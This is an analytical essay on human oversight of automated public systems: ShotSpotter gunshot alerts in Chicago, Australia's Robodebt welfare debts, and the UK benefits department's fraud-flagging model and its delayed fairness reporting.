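In January 2023 the Associated Press described a confidential 19-page guide for reviewers, written by a former police officer who had supervised one of the review centres. Reviewers consider whether the noise has the cadence of gunfire and whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". They also consider whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind", a criterion that describes a feeling without specifying what evidence should produce it. If the audio is compelling enough, it can override everything else.

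The company said in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. It did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether that was still true. Tom Chittum, a company vice president, said data from millions of incidents proved that human review "adds value, accuracy and consistency".

A 10% reversal rate suggests that the review is more than nominal and that automation bias has not stopped reviewers from overruling the software, but it does not show whether their reversals are correct. Suppose they reverse 100 of 1,000 classifications, which the company would report as 10% however many of the reversals were correct. If 80 are correct, the review leaves 60 fewer errors than the software would have made alone. If only 40 are correct, the review adds 20 errors.

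To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know the criteria reviewers use and how often they make each kind of mistake. Field reports can't fully show this. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a gunshot, police get no alert and may never learn of the mistake. Officers sent to a firework that a reviewer confirmed as a gunshot will find an empty street, but they might also find one after a real shooting. A better test would be to mix recordings of known gunshots and fireworks into those the reviewers hear.

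Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should run validation tests to show whether its reviewers improve on the software. He had helped run a study in which every human listener identified voices less accurately than a voice recognition system, but he said he did not know whether the same was true of gunshots. He also thought the one-minute limit made mistakes more likely. Matthews, Murray and Dean called for rigorous checks of the software itself in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (2022).

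The two sides also describe the reviewers differently, though neither description can replace test results. Max found job advertisements that asked for a "can do attitude" and at least a year's professional experience, preferably in a call centre, and court testimony that new reviewers got two to six weeks of mentoring. The company says it likes to hire former soldiers, police officers and musicians, and that reviewers train on hundreds of recordings of gunfire.

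### The prosecution of Michael Williams

The guide became public through a murder case. In 2020 Chicago police and prosecutors charged Michael Williams with shooting a man inside his car, and used ShotSpotter data as evidence. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

Pretrial hearings revealed that the software had first classified the noise as a firecracker, with 98% confidence. A reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot.

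For the defence, this meant the alert rested on the judgement of a reviewer whose reliability nobody outside the company could test. Max writes that no witness implicated Williams, no physical evidence connected him to the killing and he had no motive. The public defender's office issued several subpoenas for guidelines, manuals and scientific protocols. It says it received only the 19-page guide, and the company argued for more than a year that even this was a trade secret. The company acknowledges having other training and operational material, which it keeps confidential.

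ShotSpotter calls human review a positive check on the algorithm, and on that view the reviewer had corrected a software error. Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter employee, explained at a 2013 hearing that the software sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". In a separate court complaint, the company said that its software filters out likely fireworks before sending other noises to reviewers. The software had classified this noise as a firecracker with near certainty, but the filter evidently did not stop it.

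The dismissal did not settle what made the noise. The reviewer may have been right, since someone had shot the man and software can mistake a gunshot for a firework. But prosecutors believed the shot was fired inside the car, and the company says it did not design the system to detect shots inside vehicles.

A quick judgement may be good enough for sending a patrol car, since officers can look around when they arrive, but it may not be enough to prove a crime. The company promotes its data for both uses, and by 2023 its expert witnesses had testified in 250 cases in 22 states.

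### What police found when they answered alerts

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined what happened after alerts between 1 January 2020 and 31 May 2021.

| Alerts | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the company and answered by police | 50,176 | 100% |
| With any recorded outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% |
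| With an outcome that probably involved a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Linked to a documented street stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Linked to a stop in which police recovered a gun | 152 | 0.3% |

If the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are left out, the share with a probable gun crime rises to 10.9%.

These figures do not mean that 90% of the alerts were false alarms. A person can fire a gun, hit nobody and leave before police arrive. Officers may miss cartridge cases in the dark, and revolvers do not eject them. The records were also poor. Of 72 reports mentioning ShotSpotter, sampled from other stops, 13 identified a specific alert as the reason for the stop but were filed under a different event number. Conversely, an illegal gun found near an alert does not prove that anyone had just fired it.

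The true share of alerts caused by gunfire could therefore be far above 9%, but the study cannot show how far. The company argued that its alerts were themselves "digital" evidence of gun crime, but that argument assumes the alerts are correct, which is the point in question.

The inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to law enforcement. The office also found that in ten of the 72 sampled reports, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in an area when explaining why they had stopped someone or how they had acted during the stop. False alerts could therefore expose residents to police suspicion long after officers had responded to them.

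A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found a similar result. In 87% of responses to alerts, police found no evidence of a shooting or could not confirm one (Type Investigations, 2024). The comptroller urged the police to reassess the system's performance before renewing the contract. The company called the audit "gravely misinformed in its assessment of data". Like Chicago's figure, the 87% may include real shootings that police did not confirm.

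### How the same system could be 97% and 78% accurate

The company's figure of 97% covers all its customers, and an analytics firm that it commissioned verified the number. The calculation counts an alert as correct unless a customer reports an error. The company defended its record in Chicago similarly, citing "the feedback we receive from CPD regarding misses and mislocates".

This method produces high scores because officers who find nothing at the scene usually cannot tell whether the alert was false, so they have no error to report. In 2023, Chicago police emailed the company about missed or wrongly located shootings at least 575 times, equal to about 1.4% of the roughly 42,000 alerts the city was getting a year.

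Reporters from Type Investigations and the South Side Weekly, a local newspaper, took outdoor shootings and reckless discharges that police had recorded between January 2023 and August 2024, and checked whether each had a gunshot-detection alert within half a mile and one hour. These limits were much looser than the 25 metres and 60 seconds that the company promises. Even so, only about 78% of the incidents had an alert. The monthly rate ranged from about 70% in July 2023 to nearly 86% in February 2023, and never reached the 90% required by the contract. The incidents without an alert included at least 180 gun homicides.

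Police figures also showed many missed shootings, but the reported rates differ. Type Investigations reported that a police spreadsheet had no alert for 41% of fatal and nonfatal shootings in the covered area. The spreadsheet may include indoor shootings, which the system is not meant to detect. The South Side Weekly cites a police analysis that put the detection rate at about 80%.

The company called the reporters' data "highly selective and misleading". It also said that the police had never found it in breach, although the city had a financial incentive to do so. The reporters could not identify shots from silenced or very small guns, which the guarantee excludes, but such guns are rarely used in Chicago's shootings.

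More importantly, the two sides count different things. Suppose police know of 5,000 shootings, and the system detected 3,900 of them, or 78%. Suppose it also detected 10,000 real shots that left no other record. It would then have detected 13,900 of 15,000 shots, or 93%, and met its guarantee. But the alerts are the only evidence that those 10,000 shots were real, and the calculation leaves out any unrecorded shots that the system missed.

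In 2022 the system failed to detect a 55-round shooting that wounded two men. According to internal emails reported by the South Side Weekly, company executives blamed broken sensors, did not know when they could repair them, and said they could not admit this to city officials. The penalty clause was of limited use if the city had to rely on the company to disclose such failures.

### Voice recordings and unannounced sensors

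The promise about voices received more independent scrutiny than the claims about accuracy. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University's law school reviewed the company's privacy practices. The project had full access to the company's systems and controlled what it published about them. It judged the risk of voice surveillance "extremely low", according to SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026). The sensors listen constantly, but the company keeps audio only when the software or a reviewer detects a gunshot, and routinely deletes the rest.

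That review did not determine where the company would listen or for how long. In 2019 a billboard company asked the gunshot detection company to monitor electronic billboards on the city's far Northwest Side. The gunshot detection company installed sensors there with police approval, but neither it nor the city publicly acknowledged them until the South Side Weekly reported on them. The newspaper also found that the company had left sensors running in some cities that had cancelled their contracts, and had passed information from those sensors to police.

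The inspector general's office found 294 alerts outside the 12 districts that officially had sensors. Most were just across a district boundary, but 68 were further away. Some of those may have come from the billboard sensors, though errors in the location records could also explain them.

### The contract and its end

Chicago's contract with ShotSpotter, *Area Acoustic Gun Shot Detection Subscription Service* (City of Chicago, 2018), began on 20 August 2018 and allowed spending of up to $33 million over three years. The city used a rule that let it base the deal on a contract Louisville, Kentucky, had already awarded, and did not hold its own competition. In the company's announcement (ShotSpotter, 2018), Chicago's police superintendent said the system would help his department "rebuild trust with the communities that we are serving".

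In December 2020, eight months before the first term ended and before the inspector general had published any results, the city extended the contract to August 2023. This gave the city little chance to hold the company to its promises.

Brandon Johnson promised to cancel Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor, and in February 2024 his office announced that he would. But he first paid a premium to keep the system running through that summer's Democratic National Convention. The city and the company agreed on terms hours before the contract was due to expire, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *City of Chicago extends contract with ShotSpotter through September*. The service would run until 22 September, followed by a two-month transition.

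The South Side Weekly reported that Johnson's police superintendent, most of the City Council and the editorial boards of both main newspapers opposed the cancellation. Four days before the service was due to end, the council voted 33–14 to let the superintendent sign a new contract, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. No new contract followed, and the alerts stopped on schedule.

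Supporters argued that the system saved lives by sending help when nobody called 911. Records obtained by Type Investigations suggest that this happened, but not often. Between December 2020 and May 2024, police gave aid to 498 gunshot victims after an alert, and 30 of those cases had no matching 911 call.

### Did renewal enforce the promises?

The company lost one of its largest customers when the city ended the contract, but the city did not end it over a proven breach. By the company's account, the police had never declared a breach, even though the police's own figures put detection of known shootings below 90%. The reporters published their analysis after the shutdown. Johnson complained that residents had been told the system would reduce violence and lead to more arrests, and said "It's done neither", though the 90% guarantee did not cover either outcome. The inspector general's report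 cites some evidence for his complaint, a study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

Cost does not explain the decision well either. Chicago had a large budget shortfall, and campaigners said the money could be better spent. But the city then set aside $9 million for a replacement in its 2025 budget and $5 million in its 2026 budget, according to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed*. Johnson's campaign promise and his doubts about the system's benefits seem to have mattered most.

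Renewal can still give a city leverage over a supplier's terms. In September 2026 the council in Springfield, Illinois, postponed a $1.1 million, three-year ShotSpotter renewal while the mayor sought changes to the agreement (Gardner Lara, 2026, *ShotSpotter stalls*). Chicago could have used its 2020 extension to demand published error records or an independent test of the reviewers.

Events after the shutdown have helped Johnson's case. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides in Chicago fell by about 29% in 2025, and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that used to have sensors. A University of Chicago analysis found that neither crime nor police response times rose after the cancellation, according to McDevitt's *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call* (2026). Other causes may explain the fall in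 homicides, and neither result shows how accurate the alerts were.

### The search for a replacement

The city began looking for a replacement before the old system stopped operating. Officials asked for technology that could cover all of Chicago and report incidents within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy", according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. A higher percentage would not fix the old problem unless the city also specified whether the figure covers missed shots, false alerts or both, and who checks them.

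Nine companies, including SoundThinking, submitted bids. By June 2026 the search had stalled, and some of Johnson's council allies were questioning whether the city needed gunshot detection at all, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). In October, with Johnson running for re-election, the city announced a trial in six police districts. The chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, said the trial would let officials "independently evaluate vendors' claims", which the city should have been able to do before it bought ShotSpotter in 2018.

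Voters overwhelmingly backed the return of gunshot detection in a November referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reported that the city then changed its plan for the trial. On 18 November the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026). That mid-December deadline leaves little time for a trial to produce useful results before the city signs.

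## Australia's Robodebt: removing the officer who checked welfare debts

Unlike ShotSpotter, which kept human reviewers even though outsiders could not test their work, Australia's government removed the officers who had for years checked suspected welfare overpayments before claiming money back. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, began to raise debts from tax records unless the recipient could disprove them. The scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. Carney, a legal scholar, ruled against the scheme as a part-time tribunal member in 2017.

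Much of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel officials to testify and hand over documents. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints much of the commission's overview of how the scheme began and why it continued.

### How officers used to check a debt

People on benefits told Centrelink what they earned each fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The department compared the two records to look for people who seemed to have earned more than they had declared.

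A discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient about the difference. If the recipient could not explain it, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information, and only then could the department raise a debt. Officers sometimes estimated fortnightly income by averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

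### What changed in 2015 and 2016

In its May 2015 budget the government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums here are in Australian dollars). Most of the savings were to come from reviewing 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years to mid-2013. The government later added discrepancies from five more years.

Under the new process, the department wrote to the recipient with the employer's figure and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they accepted the figure or did not reply, the software divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for the difference, often with a 10% penalty. The department could deduct the money from current benefits, take the recipient's tax refund or send debt collectors.

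Recipients now had to do the officer's checking themselves, without the officer's power to require employers to produce pay records. A former casual worker could only ask for them, and some employers had gone out of business. The debts went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* describes people searching for old payslips and bank statements to prove that they did not owe the money.

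The department lowered its standard of evidence before it introduced the software. In 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme. Staff still handled these cases, but when someone didn't reply, they treated the tax data as enough to raise a debt, without the check officers used to make. The department gave the online system a limited release in July 2016, and from September it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year.

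The department deliberately removed the check because the projected savings depended on removing it. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through the first 866,857 discrepancies, so restoring the check would have meant giving up most of those savings.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above $150 in that fortnight (these rates are invented and simplified). A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 by the end of the year but owes nothing, because she received the benefit only while she was out of work.

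Her employer reports the $26,000 but gives the whole year as the period of employment. The software spreads the money over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no job. That is $850 above the limit, which would have cut her benefit by $425 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $425, or $5,525, and the 10% penalty brings her debt to $6,077.50.

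If the employer had given the right dates, the software would have assigned $2,000 to each fortnight worked and found no debt. But correct dates would not protect someone whose hours vary from week to week within the same job. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and Carney notes that the department's own data showed fewer than one in ten of its clients had one.

An honest answer could also produce a false debt. Some people logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

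### What ministers and officials said

Readers can use the commission's findings to compare the government's assurances with what officials knew. An article by Carney is the source for the 2016 promise of accuracy. Pro Bono Australia reported the minister's defence of the system in 2017, as quoted by the opposition's Linda Burney.

| Subject | At or before launch | After complaints began | What officials knew or could have known |
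|---|---|---|---|
| Method of checking income | Officials told Cabinet that it would not change | Ministers insisted that it had not changed | Officers no longer confirmed people's earnings before the department raised a debt |
| Legality | Officials told Cabinet that the scheme needed no new legislation | The Department of Social Services told the Ombudsman that it met "legislative requirements" | Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law |
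| Accuracy | Ministers promised "accurate and appropriate income testing" | The human services minister said "the system is working well" | Most people in the online system had debts based on averages |

People who heard that nothing had changed would reasonably have assumed that officers were still checking each debt, though none of these statements expressly promised that.

In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers in a briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

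Eleven days later, officials had a draft proposal for Cabinet that mentioned neither the legal risk nor averaging. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed enough to remove the problem. The expected savings and the number of reviews were still about the same. The commission also pointed out that a lawful version would have required Parliament to change the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier, and that the government could have expected strong opposition.

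By January 2017 newspapers had published many stories about false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister in December that averaging was producing errors. The Department of Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given a chance to respond and had not. The lawyer cited no statute or case in support.

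This was the best argument for the scheme, since an agency cannot let people keep overpayments by ignoring its letters. But a failure to reply was poor evidence of a debt, because some of the addresses the department used were years old and only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots. Averaging was also not a last resort if the department used it for three quarters of the people in the system.

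### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal agencies and recommends changes, but cannot order an agency to make them. In April 2017, the acting Ombudsman published the results of an investigation in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). He wrote that the system had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" from the department to the individual (quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal*, 2017). He also criticised the department's planning, testing and communication.

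However, he found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). That may have been true when someone entered the right earnings for every fortnight. But most people's debts were based on averages, so the finding gave the government a defence that the facts did not support.

Glenn made eight recommendations to improve the system's usability, transparency and fairness, and the department agreed to all of them. A follow-up by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress", but the department was still raising unlawful debts. The reforms made it easier for recipients to check the debts but did not return that job to officers.

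The Ombudsman also depended on the departments for information. They first supplied the favourable 2017 legal opinion without the 2014 advice. When his office pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over. But they claimed the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns, by letting people correct the tax data. The commission found this untrue, because the plan had always let people do this. It recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

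### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could cancel their debts. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why debts based on averaging were unlawful. Each decision bound the department only in that case. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

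The department could have appealed against Carney's decisions, which might have led to a public ruling on the law, but it neither appealed nor changed its practice. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the debt relied on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The decisions in the department's favour did not consider the relevant law as Carney's had.

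The department lost about four in five of these cases, but people who appeal are not a random sample, so this is not an error rate for the whole scheme. The total of 545 cases is more revealing. It is fewer than one for every thousand debts, so the department could lose most appeals and still collect from nearly everyone else.

The rulings may not have reached everyone who should have acted on them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch had read neither a key decision nor the 2014 legal advice. She told the commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. But they did not need to read them all to notice that the tribunal kept rejecting the same calculation. The commission recommended setting up a system to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention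 and publishing important first-level decisions.

### The Senate's inquiries

Senate committees heard public evidence from recipients, charities and officials. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, the final chapter of a 2017 inquiry, the committee recommended suspending the online system until the department fixed its procedural unfairness. The government could reject that advice, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

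A later Senate inquiry had the same difficulty as the Ombudsman. In its 2022 report, excerpted in barnoldlaw (2022), the inquiry complained that the government had repeatedly failed to provide key information and documents. The Senate could embarrass ministers, but those willing to accept that could continue the scheme and withhold the legal advice.

### The Amato case

Unlike the earlier safeguards, a court could rule authoritatively on whether averaging could prove a debt. But it could do so only if someone was willing to sue and their debt was still in dispute. In Madeleine Masterton's early test case, the department cancelled her debt before the Federal Court could rule on the scheme. Cancelling one debt cost very little compared with the savings that a ruling would have threatened.

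Deanna Amato's case in the same court succeeded. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no valid basis for her debt, and the court made orders to that effect. The orders settled only her claim, but the government had now admitted in court that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, and hundreds of thousands of other debts were based on the same method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the government announced in the same month that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

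The limits of the safeguards help explain why that concession took four years. The Ombudsman and the Senate could examine the whole scheme but not stop it, and the tribunal could make binding decisions only on single debts. The department could also limit what the investigators saw and which cases reached a court. Ministers were counting on the savings, so they had little reason to ask again whether the scheme was lawful.

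### Repayment and compensation

A class action added financial pressure on the government, which settled it in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averages. According to Gregoire and Nedim, when Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he held that authorities must make sure a debt has "a proper basis in law" before they try to recover it.

The department had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily reported. The larger figure of 526,000 includes many people who were issued a debt but had not paid it. According to Carney, the government had to repay or write off a total of $1.751 billion, slightly more than the whole 2015 package was supposed to save.

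Refunds gave people back their own money but did not compensate them for the harm they suffered in the meantime. Some had gone without food, and some had killed themselves. The first settlement included $112 million but did not account for what the commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers went back to court, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved another $548.5 million. This included $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The total cost to the government is now above $2.4 billion.

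The new compensation is more than four times the earlier $112 million, which suggests that the commission's power to obtain internal documents greatly helped the claimants. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to exempt the payments from income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the law, compensation for a false welfare debt could have reduced the recipient's benefits.

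### The recommendations on automated decisions

Two of the commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under that framework, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

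The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, at least in principle, but it could accept a recommendation to "consider" a law without passing one. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on *Automated Decision-Making Reform* from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government was still planning to develop the framework, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026). Neither recommendation appears to have become law by late 2026.

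Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, tried to speed things up with her own bill in September. It would require agencies to assess risks before automating a decision and explain the result to the person affected. In high-risk systems, a human would have to be able to override the software. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

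Parliament has already passed a more limited requirement as part of a wider privacy reform. From 10 December 2026, organisations must include key details about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). This overlaps with the commission's call for plain-language explanations, but a general notice on a website would not have told a Robodebt recipient how the department had calculated their debt.

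A newer welfare system shows that legislation alone may not guarantee human review. Under the targeted compliance framework, software records whether unemployed people meet their obligations and can suspend their payments. Parliament had changed the law so that certain penalties were no longer automatic and a decision-maker had to consider all of the person's circumstances first. Carney reports that in August 2025 the Ombudsman found that nobody had programmed this change into the system. The government had therefore never applied the human judgement that the law required. Deloitte consultants could not confirm that any aspect of the system was lawful.

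Cancellations are uncommon, at around 50 a quarter, but the system issued payment suspensions to 194,670 people in a single quarter. In October 2026, the employment department announced that some of the most severe penalties, which it had begun to halt more than two years earlier, would resume later that month. It said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions, according to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*.

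## Britain's benefits department: a human decision and promised evidence of fairness

At Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), a member of staff still decides whether a suspicious request for money is fraudulent, a step that Robodebt removed. Since May 2022, the department has used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases, to choose which requests for an early benefit payment staff should check. It promised that a person would always make the decision, and that it would assess whether the software affected some groups unfairly and report the results every year.

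No public evidence shows that the department has broken its promise that a person makes the final decision, but that decision cannot correct bias in whom the software selects. The department also promised evidence of fairness, which should have exposed any such bias, but it provided that evidence a year late and only in part.

### What a flag does

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before their first payment arrives can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

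Applicants once had to attend an appointment in person before getting an advance. After the department let people apply online, it received a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to audit figures cited in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). The software was one of several controls the department then introduced.

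The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the procedure. The software learns from past requests and scores each new one for the probability of fraud. If the score passes a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who reviews the information and approves or rejects the request. The claimant may have to find and send more evidence. A claimant whose request is rejected can ask again, and the rejection does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

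In 2024–25, the median delay for flagged requests that caseworkers later approved was one day. People not flagged by any fraud check usually got their money the same day. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

A caseworker decides before any payment is refused, but after it has been paused. The department's assurance that the software makes no automated decisions therefore applies to whether to pay, but not to whether to delay the payment and ask for evidence.

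The department has taken automation bias seriously. Caseworkers do not see the score and do not know that the software sent them the request. They also get some randomly chosen low-scoring requests, so they cannot assume that every request is suspicious. Police examiners in New York and Detroit, by contrast, know that they are checking candidates a computer selected.

It is harder to tell how carefully caseworkers review flagged requests. The department has disclosed that caseworkers rejected about 7,000 of them over three years, but neither its fairness assessment nor its transparency record gives the total number flagged. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often caseworkers disagree with the software.

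### Why careful caseworkers cannot make the selection fair

Suppose groups A and B each make 10,000 requests for advances, and 100 requests in each group are fraudulent. The software flags 200 requests from A and 600 from B, and the caseworkers who check them never make a mistake. These numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged requests | 200 | 600 |
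| Flagged, fraudulent and rejected | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, honest and paid after a check | 150 | 520 |
| Fraudulent but never flagged | 50 | 20 |

Even though every caseworker's decision is right, an honest person in B is about three and a half times as likely as an honest person in A to have a payment paused. The caseworkers cannot undo that pause. They also cannot stop the 50 fraudulent requests from A that the software let through, because they never see those requests.

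The results can also make the bias worse. The department's records would show 80 frauds in B and only 50 in A, so software retrained on them would rate requests from B as riskier. The real department feeds the outcomes of reviews back into its software. Its random checks of low-scoring requests could correct this error, but only if the department makes enough of them and uses the results in training.

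An analyst could detect the problem by comparing how often flags are right. In this example, 25% of flags are right in A but only 13% in B. The department's fairness analysis makes a similar comparison, so it matters whether people outside the department can read it.

### The promise to report

In July 2022, the department's accounts and the accompanying audit publicly confirmed for the first time that it was using machine learning against fraud, according to *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* by the legal charity Public Law Project. A year later the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, warned of an "inherent risk" that the algorithms would select too many people from vulnerable or legally protected groups, Tech Monitor reported.

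UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* described a weekly fairness analysis that the department was already running. Early tests covered age, gender and pregnancy. The auditors called the results largely inconclusive, but the department had found some evidence of bias towards older claimants in some models, according to a freedom of information release from the National Audit Office (2024).

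Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, then concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department responded by promising to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 accounts, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, confirmed in a letter that it would report annually on the effects on protected groups and vulnerable claimants.

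In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, a minister repeated that the results would appear in summer 2024. The minister added that screening "has not identified any areas of concern", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence about older claimants.

In its accounts, published on 22 July 2024, the department gave the results in one sentence, reporting that the analysis did not "present any immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact". It withheld the rest, saying that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

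The charity used freedom of information law to obtain the 11-page analysis, dated February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined (age, disability, marital status and nationality), both in whom the software referred and in what happened to them. The analysis did not examine sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment, and it covered race only through nationality.

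A statistically significant difference is one that chance is unlikely to explain, though it may still be small or have a good reason. So the sentence in the accounts was not necessarily false, but MPs who read it could not have known that the department had found a disparity everywhere it looked.

In January 2025 the committee asked for the results again, "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*. The department briefed MPs privately in June and published detailed results for the first time in July, a year after it had promised to.

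The concern about fraudsters has some merit. A criminal with a choice of stolen identities could use a table of flag rates to find the age group that is checked least often. But the department published such a table in 2025 and kept the software running, so it evidently came to consider the risk acceptable.

### What the 2025 assessment found

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the software flagged their requests and how often those flags were right, meaning that a caseworker refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

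| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

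The software flagged people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

The clearest sign of error is in the figures for people aged 55 to 65. The software flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but those flags were correct only slightly more than half as often. The figures for non-UK nationals are more ambiguous. Their flags were about as accurate as those for UK nationals, so their higher flagging rate could reflect more fraud among those requests, including fraud by people posing as foreign claimants. Even so, an honest foreign claimant was more than twice as likely as an honest British one to face a check. If caseworkers wrongly refused foreign claimants who struggled to produce documents, the accuracy figure would count those refusals as correct flags.

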